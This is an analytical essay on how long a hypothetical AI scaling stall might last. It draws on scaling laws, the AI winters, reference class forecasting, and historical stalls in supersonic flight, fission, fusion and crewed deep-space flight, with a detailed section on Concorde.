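# Would an AI scaling stall last? Evidence from supersonic flight, nuclear fission, fusion and crewed deep-space flight

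## What a scaling stall would be and why the choice of precedent matters

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving models by making them larger and using more data and computing power, including for more training on reasoning. A scaling stall would be a period of years in which further scaling no longer brought substantial gains in what AI can do, or in which developers could no longer pay for the next step or build it. No such stall has happened so far, so any estimate of how long one would last is conditional on one occurring. The usual precedent is the two AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed and later recovered. Outside AI, supersonic passenger flight, fusion energy and crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit all stalled for decades, as did nuclear fission power in some countries. An analyst who takes the AI winters as a guide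 will expect a short interruption, while one who uses these four technologies will expect a stall of a generation or more.

### What developers scale, and what each step costs

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn by predicting text. A training program compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment (a token) with the real one, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token more likely. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that come next. Developers can increase the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training.

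Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what those increases buy. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the curve was

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

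where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $C_c$ is a constant that depends on how one cuts the text into tokens. A relation of this form is a power law, and in AI it goes by the name of a scaling law. The small exponent matters most. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next cut of 11% takes another multiplication by ten. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million.

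| Compute, relative to the first run | Loss, relative to the first run | Cost, if the first run costs $1 million and prices stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | $1 million |
| 10 | 0.89 | $10 million |
| 100 | 0.79 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | $1 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | $10 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | $1 trillion |

The last column is only an illustration. It overstates how fast real bills grow, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each operation. But efficiency would have to improve tenfold for each tenfold increase in computation just to keep the bill level.

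The formula covers only prediction error. How much a given fall in loss improves a model's ability to repair software or prove a theorem has to be measured separately, as does what anyone would pay for that ability. A stall could therefore begin while the loss was still falling on trend, because the next scale-up cost more than investors would put up.

It could also begin because the curve bent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end of their range, but they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, builds this in by adding a floor:

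$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much compute one added, and only the gap above it shrinks as a power of compute. The text treats the law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. Researchers also don't agree on why the power law appears, so nobody can derive where the curve would bend. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines the popular suggestion that it comes from power laws already present in the data, such as the regular decline of word frequencies in human language.

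Shortages can also cause a stall. Parameters and data have to grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needed about five times the data, and that holding either fixed while the other grew brought diminishing returns. A developer with plenty of chips but no new text would face those diminishing returns, and one with plenty of text but no electricity could not scale far either.

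Developers call this first phase of training pretraining. Since about 2024 they have also scaled the training that follows it. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Microsoft AI (2026) designed this stage of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs", meaning that scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time training increases by the same factor. Equal gains therefore require ever larger increases in training, as they do in pretraining. Developers can also let a finished model use more compute while it works out an answer.

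The newer methods explain why an earlier alarm proved false. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines in the autumn of 2024 announced that scaling was dead, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people the following February, seemed to confirm this. For GPT-5, the company turned to heavy post-training of a smaller model, according to an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI. Returns to pretraining had looked weak for a while, and another input, post-training, took over. A full scaling stall would require all of these inputs to stop yielding gains at the same time, or at least the money for them to run out.

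No scaling stall is under way as of December 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as plausible, possibly because of bottlenecks in data or energy. It also describes steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible.

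### How long the AI winters lasted

In the conventional account, the first winter began with promises that researchers could not keep. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report attacking the case for funding machine intelligence in Britain, and in the same period the US Congress restricted the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, to work with a direct military use. The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write after interviewing specialists. Companies found that these systems needed permanent maintenance staff, DARPA abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market collapsed. Interest returned on a large scale in the 2010s with neural networks, the technique behind today's models.

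The common dates for the two AI winters are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. By those dates, each lasted six years, or seven counting both end years. A forecaster using AI's own history would normally expect a stall to last that long. Other accounts extend the second winter to 2000.

The historian Thomas Haigh disagrees with both entries. His 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, points out that the main American association of AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the winter. Cuts hit a few elite laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period. His 2024 sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, accepts the second winter but describes it as much longer, "a two-decade slump". He noted that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and mentions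 were still falling.

Membership numbers and word counts are rough measures, and membership reflects interest in the field more than funding for it. Still, Haigh's revision seriously weakens the reassuring view that AI's past stalls were short. Instead of two winters of six years, there would be a single one of about twenty, just short of the 25 years that would make it a lasting stall. The field then recovered, but expert systems did not. A rival technique, which its practitioners had kept going under names such as pattern recognition, replaced them. If scaling stalled and something quite different revived AI two decades later, that could fairly be called either a temporary stall of AI or a permanent end to scaling.

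### Forecasting from a class of past cases

Research on how to use precedents includes Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people lean on singular information even when it is scarce, which makes their plans too optimistic. Any particular delay to a building is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. They recommended asking how long such projects usually take.

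*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells how Kahneman learned this from experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's own expert about comparable teams. He said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this all along but had not thought to use it. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

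The method that grew out of this work is reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will turn out, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred within it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps: choose the class, establish the average and spread of its outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the new case, judge how well such intuitions predict, and pull the estimate towards the class average accordingly. The last step amounts to

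$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + r \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

with $r$ running from 0, when intuition predicts nothing, to 1, when it predicts perfectly.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst guesses that a scaling stall would last ten years, and sets $r$ at 0.2 because nobody has much of a record in predicting when stalls end. The forecast is 6.8 years if the class average is six years, and 34 years if the average is forty. The guess and $r$ are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the choice of class.

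The arithmetic does not settle that choice. This is known as the reference class problem, which arises because one case belongs to many classes and its probability changes with the class. A scaling stall would be a setback in AI, which suggests the AI winters as precedents. It would also be a setback in a technology whose every advance costs more than the last, which suggests reactors and Moon rockets. Some forecasters have also compared AI with the speed of aircraft. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as the frequency one, including the subjective interpretation, which treats probability as a personal degree of belief.

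Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable. Kahneman and Tversky used books to show how these demands conflict. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison for a new one, but the new book may be unlike anything the author has done before. Hard-cover novels in general give better statistics but resemble the new book less. For an AI stall, the AI winters correspond to the author's other books. There have been only two, or one if Haigh is right, and they hit a field that depended on a handful of government sponsors and had little to sell. Today's developers, by contrast, have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues.

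Kahneman and Tversky also suggested changing the quantity one predicts when cases look too different to compare. Projects in unrelated industries can be compared by the percentage by which they overran their budgets, even though their development costs have little in common. Similarly, airliners, reactors and language models share no unit of performance, but a stall in any of them can be measured in years.

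A sceptic can still object that AI is too new to forecast from precedent. Kahneman and Tversky themselves allowed that some problems are "essentially unique", and one of their examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Flyvbjerg grants that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecast from history can miss outcomes that lie outside all of it. The objection justifies wide error bars but not ignoring the record, since a forecaster who ignores it falls back on intuition alone. The 1977 paper's more modest claim, that distributional information gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, holds up well. The history of supersonic flight and Moon landings makes it hard to dismiss a fifty-year stall as absurd, as someone who had looked only at the AI winters might.

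### What hangs on the choice

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on continued scaling. In these arguments, models improve until they surpass people at most tasks, and people then lose control of them or use them to do enormous harm. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace such forecasts to assumptions about how technology in general develops, which technical expertise cannot settle. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named two conditions for a transformation on this scale: current technological trends must continue, and superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one, must be feasible. A scaling stall would break the first condition without showing that superintelligence is infeasible.

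A long stall would greatly weaken the argument that scaling will produce dangerously capable AI, as well as delaying the predicted date. Suppose an analyst expects such a system in 2032, but a stall begins in 2028. If the stall lasts six years and progress then resumes at the old pace, the date moves to 2038. Much the same companies would probably be building much the same kind of model under somewhat different laws, so the argument would still apply with the later date. If the stall lasts fifty years, the date moves to 2082, and it is no longer believable that progress would pick up where it left off. By then researchers might have found reliable ways to control such systems, governments might have restricted them, or AI might rely on techniques to which today's arguments do not apply.

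A scaling stall would remove only part of the risk from AI. Models built before the stall could still do harm, and a method other than scaling could restart progress with little warning, as neural networks did after expert systems failed.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A government that mistook a six-year stall for a lasting one might close its testing institutes and let its specialists move to other work shortly before it needed them again. If it mistook a fifty-year stall for a short one, it would pay for decades of readiness that nobody used. That would be wasteful, but probably less harmful than the first mistake if the arguments about catastrophe are even partly right.

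## Deciding what counts as a stall and how long it lasted

People disagree about whether there was a first AI winter largely because some count members and others count grants. Any claim about how long a stall lasted also depends on which measure the analyst picks, how little progress they count as none, and when they date the start and end. If the stall is still going on, its length so far is only a minimum.

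The measure also determines the kind of stall. In a capability stall, the best performance anyone achieves stops improving. In a deployment stall, the technology works, but its use shrinks or stops growing. Cost needs its own data series because engineers can improve a machine without making it cheaper.

Deployment can lag capability by decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. For the next 25 years, a count of driverless taxis would have stayed at zero, even though self-driving cars improved greatly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread.

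### Aviation on four measures

Aviation has long records of both performance and use. The fuel column in the table below needs a calculation, for which Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst (2005), in *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft*, supply the weights, ranges and seat counts of eleven airliners. An aircraft's maximum take-off weight, minus the most it may weigh without fuel, is the fuel it can carry with a full load. Dividing by the distance it can then fly and by the number of seats gives

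$$\text{fuel per seat-km} = \frac{\text{maximum take-off weight} - \text{maximum zero-fuel weight}}{\text{range} \times \text{seats}}$$

For the 1959 Boeing 707-320 with the densest seating, that is (141,500 − 83,185) / (6,108 × 189), or about 0.051 kg. The method ignores reserve fuel, so it somewhat overstates real consumption, especially for propeller aircraft.

| Around | Official air speed record, km/h | Cruising speed of a large airliner, km/h | Fuel per seat-km, g | World traffic, billion passenger-km |
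|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 576 | 172 (Ford Tri-Motor) | – | – |
| 1950 | 1,080 | 560 (Lockheed Constellation) | 23 (Super Constellation, 1952) | 28 |
| 1960 | 2,456 | 897 (Boeing 707) | 51 (Boeing 707-320, 1959) | – |
| 1970 | 3,332 | 907 (Boeing 747) | – | 382 |
| 1990 | 3,530 | 939 (Boeing 747-400) | 21 (Boeing 777-200, 1995) | 1,600 (1987) |
| 2024 | 3,530 | 902 (Airbus A350) | – | 9,098 |

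The speed record has stood since July 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, set it. (The official series leaves out rocket planes, one of which flew about twice as fast in 1967.) Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier, with the first big jets. According to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the 707 cruised at 525 knots, or 972 km/h, and the airliners of 2009 at 480 to 510 knots, so speeds may have fallen a little. These figures are for typical airliners. The speed of the fastest airliner in service more than doubled in 1976, when Concorde began flying passengers, and dropped back in 2003, when Concorde retired.

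Air traffic kept growing. It has increased roughly 300-fold since 1950, even allowing for the Soviet Union's absence from the 1950 and 1970 figures, which come from *World Air Travel Demand, 1950-1980*. Passenger numbers passed one billion in 1987, according to Australian Aviation's *1987 A Boom Year for Air Transport*, and reached 4.7 billion in 2024, according to *Presentation of 2024 Air Transport Statistical Results* from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. World figures for the 1930s are lacking, but *Air Development*, a newspaper item of the time, put the number of passengers carried by US air transport companies in 1935 at 800,000.

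Whether airliner fuel efficiency stalled depends on the starting point. Fuel consumption per seat roughly doubled when airlines replaced propeller aircraft with jets to gain speed, and then took decades to come down again. Efficiency has improved greatly since the first jets, but by the 1990s it was barely better than that of the last propeller airliners. The best of those, a Lockheed of 1956, used 20.5 grams of fuel per seat-kilometre, compared with 19.6 for the Airbus A330-300 of 1995. Peeters and colleagues concluded that the last propeller airliners were about as efficient as the average jet of 2005.

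For more recent years, *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025) measured fuel per tonne carried, a slightly different measure from fuel per seat. It found that fuel per tonne fell 43% for newly delivered jets between 1970 and 2024, with flat stretches from 1990 to 2005 and again after 2020.

During the false alarm about AI scaling in autumn 2024, the columnist Parmy Olson compared it to aviation, which "did not stall, it transformed". Her article, carried by the Taipei Times, pointed out that airliners had become safer, cheaper to run and more fuel-efficient. That fairly describes jets since 1960, but aviation did stall if progress means crossing the Atlantic faster each decade.

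### How little progress counts as none

Few measures stop improving entirely, so identifying a stall requires a threshold. One workable rule is that a stall starts in the first year whose best result nobody beats by 10% within the next ten years. It ends when someone does beat that result by 10%. By this rule, the air speed stall began in 1965, because the 1976 record was only 6% higher, and it has lasted at least 61 years. If any new record counts as progress, the stall began in 1976 and has lasted 50 years.

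Thresholds can matter far more than that. In Katja Grace's survey of sudden jumps in technology (Grace 2020), no structure overtook the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and none exceeded it by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Requiring a 20% gain instead of any gain adds 578 years to the stall.

The ten-year window excludes temporary dips. Air passenger numbers fell by 60% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and did not pass their 2019 level until 2024. That dip does not belong in the same category as Concorde. *World Air Travel and World Air Freight Carried, 1950-2021* lists earlier setbacks from recessions, wars and terrorism, and traffic rebounded from those too.

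A fixed percentage also sets the same threshold for new and mature technologies, although progress usually slows as a design approaches its limits. Processor clock speed, for example, is the number of cycles a chip completes each second. It rose about 29% a year from Intel's 8086 chip of 1978, which ran at 5 million cycles a second, to its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, which ran at 3.8 billion. Heat then limited further increases, and the fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, a rise of 2.5% a year since 2004. That is 28% a decade, so it doesn't count as a stall under the 10% rule, though most engineers would say that clock speed stalled around 2004. It does count as a stall if the threshold is instead a tenth of the technology's own earlier growth rate.

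Total computing power, however, kept growing. The world's fastest supercomputer performed about 36 trillion calculations a second in mid-2004 and 1.7 quintillion in late 2024, nearly 50,000 times as many, largely because designers put more processors to work side by side. A forecast of computing power based on clock speed would have been far too low.

Even in a good dataset, it can be unclear when a stall began. Hameed and Rutherford date the stall in aircraft fuel efficiency from 1990, which makes it fifteen years long. But by their own five-year averages, fuel burn was still falling by 1.3% a year in 1990–94, so the stall could equally be dated from 1995, which makes it ten years long. ICAO's efficiency metric, which depends less on the mix of aircraft that airlines happen to buy, kept improving by around 1% a year through the 1990s, so by that measure there was no stall.

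### Dating the four cases

If a stall had not ended when the data stopped, statisticians call it a censored observation. Its true length is unknown, but it is at least as long as the part observed. This can happen because the stall is still going on or because the dataset ends too early. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of plateaus that its compiler dated by eye, contains both kinds. Its series on the efficiency of steam power plants goes flat in 1960 and ends in 1970, so the plateau appears to last ten years but may have lasted much longer. It also lists the human altitude record, set in 1970 and still unbroken at the time, as a stall of 53 years and counting. The Artemis II crew broke that record when they flew around the Moon in April 2026, ending the stall after 56 years.

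The table applies the same treatment to the four technologies. Its dates are defensible but not the only ones possible.

| Case | Measure | Kind of stall | Start | End or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | Size of the supersonic airliner fleet | Deployment | 1980, when the last Concorde was delivered | Running; at least 46 years |
| Nuclear fission power, United States | Reactors on which construction begins | Deployment | Late 1970s | Four starts in 2013, after about 35 years; no return to the earlier pace |
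| Fusion energy, magnetic machines | Best measured ratio of fusion power to heating power | Capability | 1997 | Record unbroken at the end of 2025; at least 28 years |
| Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit | People making the trip | Deployment at first, then capability as the means of going disappeared | December 1972 | Ended April 2026, after 53 years |

Of the four cases, supersonic flight is the one where the length of the stall depends most on the starting date. If the stall began when Concorde retired in 2003, it has lasted only 23 years. It could also end fairly soon, since the American company Boom Supersonic is aiming to bring an airliner into service in 2029, according to MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026), though a company's target date is weak evidence. For fission, it is hard to decide whether a handful of new reactors ends a stall. The length of the fusion stall depends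 on whether laser experiments count. If they do, the gap is 25 years, because an American laser experiment in December 2022 released more fusion energy than the laser light had delivered.

None of the four stalls can be classed as permanent, because nobody can observe permanence. A stall either has ended or might still end. An observer in 1300 would have had nearly 4,000 years of evidence that the Great Pyramid's height record would last forever, but it was broken within eleven years. An analyst can, however, observe whether a stall has lasted for a stated length of time.

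The 25-year threshold for calling a stall lasting is a convention, with some justification. Twenty-five years is most of a working life, so few of the people who built the last machine will be there to build the next one. It is also long enough for laws, companies and techniques to change in ways that would undercut present arguments about AI. A stall that has run for less than 25 years and hasn't ended can't yet be classed as lasting or temporary.

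On the dates in the table, all four stalls count as lasting. If the threshold were lowered to 15 years, all four would still count, and supersonic flight would count even if its stall began in 2003. The 22-year stall in clock speed would also count, as would the second AI winter if it lasted two decades, as Haigh has it, so AI's own history would include a lasting stall. With a threshold of 40 years, only supersonic flight and crewed deep-space flight would clearly qualify. Fission in the United States would qualify only if the 2013 construction starts did not end its stall, and magnetic fusion could not qualify until 2037.

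### Four different stalls in AI

The same choices apply to AI, where at least four quite different events could make headlines as "the stall".

A stall could also mean that pretraining loss stops falling. A 10% rule works badly here, because reducing loss by about 10% takes ten times the compute. It is better to test whether loss is falling more slowly than the scaling law predicts. Suppose the law predicts that a tenfold increase in compute will lower a model's loss from 2.00 to 1.78, but developers only get it down to 1.95. That is less than a quarter of the expected gain. If this happens repeatedly, with different data and training methods, the scaling curve has probably bent.

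Task performance might stop improving, meaning that new models could do nothing important that old ones could not. This is the plainest kind of capability stall and the one that matters most for arguments about dangerous AI. Measuring it requires tests on which scores can still rise substantially, because once models score 98% on a test, their scores will flatten even if their abilities keep improving. Loss can't replace these tests, because post-training can raise performance without changing the loss.

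Growth in compute might stop for lack of money, chips or electricity. Developers would still have very large computers, and better algorithms could keep producing gains. An analyst should state whether they are measuring the largest single training run or all the computing power in use, because a company could stop enlarging its training runs and spend the money on serving customers instead.

Adoption might stop growing while models keep improving, for example if customers find them too expensive or governments restrict them. The reverse seems at least as likely. If Brooks is right about how fast software spreads, adoption could keep growing for two decades after capability stops improving, just as air traffic has grown about 24-fold since 1970 even though airliners fly no faster.

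Only two of these events would meet the definition of a scaling stall given at the outset: flat task performance despite continued scaling, and an end to compute growth that developers cannot overcome. A bend in the loss curve alone would not, nor would a slump in adoption, though either might lead to a scaling stall by frightening investors.

A ten-year window is also far too slow for most decisions, because nobody could confirm before 2038 that a stall had begun in 2028. A provisional test of two or three years would be more useful, though it would produce some false alarms. A two-year test would have been long enough to dismiss the alarm of autumn 2024.

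## Supersonic passenger flight: fast aircraft that few airlines could afford

In the 1960s many airlines expected supersonic airliners to replace subsonic jets on long routes, as jets had just replaced propeller aircraft. Governments paid for three designs. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, the Soviet Union developed the Tupolev Tu-144, and at the end of 1966 the US government chose the Boeing 2707 as the American supersonic transport. The table gives their speeds as Mach numbers, which are multiples of the local speed of sound. Mach 1 is about 1,060 km/h at the altitudes where airliners cruise.

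| Aircraft | Planned cruising speed | Airline interest at its peak | Built | Passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Mach 2 | Options on more than 70, from 16 airlines | 20 | 1976–2003 |
| Tu-144 | Mach 2 | The Soviet airline Aeroflot only | 16 | 1977–78 |
| Boeing 2707 | Mach 2.7 | Delivery positions for about 120, from 26 airlines | 0 | None |

The Soviet Tu-144 made its first flight on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the type never became reliable. Aeroflot made only 55 passenger flights with it, all between Moscow and Alma-Ata, and stopped after seven months. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts that Congress cancelled funding for the American project in 1971. Boeing had not yet completed a prototype.

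Concorde worked, but only two airlines bought it. Its estimated development cost rose from about £150 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, and nearly all the others followed. British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for Concorde, ordered nine between them and later took the last five for almost nothing because nobody else wanted them. The other six of the twenty built were test aircraft.

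Concorde carried passengers for 27 years and halved the journey time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). British Airways made an operating profit on it for much of that time, but only because taxpayers had already paid for its development. The airline's Concordes carried about 2.5 million passengers, roughly as many as the world's airlines carried every five hours in 2024. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in late 2001, when demand for air travel was weak, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the retirement to safety concerns, high operating costs and weak demand.

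### Why speed costs fuel

An aircraft pushes on the air in front of it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, or Mach 1. Below Mach 1, the disturbance travels ahead of the aircraft and the air has time to move aside. Above Mach 1, the aircraft catches up with its own disturbances, which pile up into shock waves. The engines have to supply the energy that the shock waves carry away, and this extra resistance is called wave drag.

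The shape of the aircraft determines how large it is. For a slender body with volume $v$ and length $l$, the smallest possible wave drag is

$$D_{\text{wave}} = q\,\frac{128\,v^2}{\pi\,l^4}$$

where $q$, the dynamic pressure, depends on the speed and on the density of the air. Doubling the volume without lengthening the body quadruples the wave drag, so a supersonic airliner has to be long and thin. Concorde was 62 metres long, not much shorter than a 747, but its cabin was only 2.6 metres wide and held about 100 people. The thin, swept-back wings that keep wave drag down are also poor at producing lift.

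Designers sum this up in the lift-to-drag ratio, the number of tonnes an aircraft can hold up for each tonne of drag. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by this ratio. Multiplying that thrust by the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, $c$, gives the fuel burned per hour. Dividing again by the speed $V$ gives the fuel burned per kilometre. The aircraft also gets lighter as it goes, and adding up the whole flight gives the Breguet range equation:

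$$R = \frac{V}{c} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \ln\frac{W_{\text{start}}}{W_{\text{end}}}$$

Here $R$ is the distance flown, $L/D$ is the lift-to-drag ratio, and the two $W$s are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. With approximate figures for Concorde and the first Boeing 747 model, the equation gives the fuel each would need to cruise 5,600 km, about the distance from London to New York.

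| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed $V$, km/h | 2,150 | 907 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust $c$ | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| $V/c$, km | 1,790 | 1,440 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Share of take-off weight burned over 5,600 km | 36% | 20% |
| Maximum take-off weight per seat, tonnes | 1.85 | 0.91 |
| Fuel per seat, kg | about 670 | about 190 |

Concorde's engines burned almost twice as much fuel per hour as the 747's for the same thrust, but Concorde flew more than twice as far in that hour. Its ratio of speed to fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust, $V/c$, was therefore about a quarter higher. Its much lower lift-to-drag ratio far outweighed this advantage. Concorde also weighed twice as much per seat, because its thin fuselage had little room for passengers. Together, these differences made its fuel consumption per seat about three and a half times that of the 747.

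The equation leaves out the climb and the reserve fuel. A cruder method, dividing the fuel in full tanks by range and seats, gives about 145 grams per seat-kilometre for Concorde and 47 for the 747, a factor of three. By either method, the gap was too large for better engines alone to close. The narrow cabin also raised other costs per passenger, because the airline had to spread the crew's pay, the maintenance and the price of the aircraft over only 100 tickets.

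### The boom, Oklahoma City and the ban

Shock waves also reach the ground. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the shocks from different parts of an aircraft merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People below hear them as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes Mach 1, so the boom from one flight across a continent reaches a strip tens of kilometres wide from coast to coast.

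In 1964 the FAA tested whether the public would tolerate sonic booms. Over six months, military jets produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day and none at night. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times. At the first interview, about 90% thought they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely. By the third, 73% did.

Supporters of the American airliner could cite the large majority in favour, while opponents could cite the quarter of the city that still objected after six months of booms. The FAA made the booms stronger as the tests went on, up to about 2 pounds per square foot (psf) of extra air pressure, so nobody can tell how much of the decline in support came from louder booms and how much from accumulated irritation. Residents also knew that the tests would end, whereas airline service would have continued and might have included night flights.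 On balance, the tests made regular service look somewhat better than it would have been, and it still looked bad. Concorde's boom was about as strong as the strongest in the tests.

BNN Bloomberg calls the experiment a major catalyst for the end of supersonic travel over the United States. The FAA proposed a ban in 1970, and it took effect in spring 1973. The rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the country, however little noise reached the ground, because researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept. The agency could grant exceptions for tests, but it has issued only four in more than fifty years. In 1978 it extended the ban to flights over the sea whose booms reached the American coast.

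### Which cause mattered most

The usual explanations for the stall are the physical demands of supersonic speed, the ban, the 1973 oil shock and the arrival of cheap wide-body jets. All four hurt Concorde, but to judge how much each mattered, we need to ask whether supersonic airliners would have spread without it.

The timing is strong evidence against blaming the stall on oil. Congress had stopped the 2707 more than two years before the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, and Pan Am and TWA had turned down Concorde nine months before it. The embargo then roughly quadrupled the price of crude. Concorde needed over three times as much fuel per seat as subsonic airliners, so each price rise added over three times as much to its fuel cost per seat. That helps explain why no airline ordered it in the later 1970s, but not why supersonic airliners made no comeback in the 1990s. By 1998 oil was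 about as cheap, after inflation, as it had been before the embargo. NASA and Boeing had spent much of that decade studying a 300-seat airliner for Mach 2.4, but Boeing lost interest and NASA closed the programme in 1999. Without the oil shock Concorde might have sold a few more aircraft in the 1970s, but probably not enough to prevent the stall.

The wide-body jet looks like a stronger candidate, but ordinary jets were already good enough and cheap enough to beat Concorde without it, and the Boeing 747 widened their lead. The 747 entered service in 1970 with about 366 seats, and Boeing eventually built more than 1,500 of them. Boeing had half expected supersonic airliners to replace it, and put the cockpit above the main deck so that the 747 could later carry freight loaded through a door in its nose. If nobody had built a wide-body, Concorde would have had to compete with the Boeing 707.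 With the densest seating, a 707 burned 51 grams of fuel per seat-kilometre by the full-tanks method, hardly more than the 747. Few airlines packed it that tightly, so the real difference was larger, and the 747 saved on other costs too. But Concorde would still have used at least twice as much fuel per seat as the 707.

The reason to blame the ban is that it closed the world's largest domestic air market. New York to Los Angeles is about 4,000 km, well within Concorde's range. With that market open, manufacturers could have spread their costs over more aircraft and perhaps paid for the improved model they had designed but never built. But demand was low on ocean routes, where the ban did not apply. Air France stopped flying Concorde to Rio de Janeiro and Caracas in 1982. Even London to New York, one of the world's busiest and richest long routes, kept only a few aircraft occupied.

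Ocean routes were an imperfect test of demand for supersonic travel, because Concorde could not cross the Pacific, where its speed would have saved the most time, without stopping for fuel. It was therefore confined mainly to the Atlantic, which limited demand. But its range was short because of its poor lift-to-drag ratio, so this limit also came from physics. The Soviet Union had no ban on supersonic flight over land, and the Tu-144's only passenger route was entirely over land, but the aircraft was too unreliable to show much about demand. If the United States had allowed sonic booms over land, airlines might well have bought several dozen more supersonic airliners, but they seem much less likely to have bought hundreds.

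If supersonic flight had cost no more per seat than subsonic flight, passengers could have crossed the Atlantic in half the time for the same fare, and airlines without supersonic aircraft would have lost their customers on those routes. The ban would have kept supersonic aircraft off transcontinental routes, but they would have stayed in service elsewhere. The physical cost is the only one of the four causes whose absence would almost certainly have prevented the stall. The ban was the second most important cause because it removed the most plausible additional market. An AI scaling stall caused by lack of money could look much the same, with the next level of performance technically available but at a price few customers would pay.

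### What has changed by late 2026

Physics still makes supersonic flight expensive, but the United States may soon lift its ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which would show how much the ban mattered. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and on 30 June 2026 the agency announced its proposal. Operators could exceed Mach 1 over land if the extra pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's boom, and if they first showed the FAA how they would keep it there. The FAA also planned a second rule, on take-off and landing noise. It aims to finalise both by mid-2027, according to *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (Walsh, 2026).

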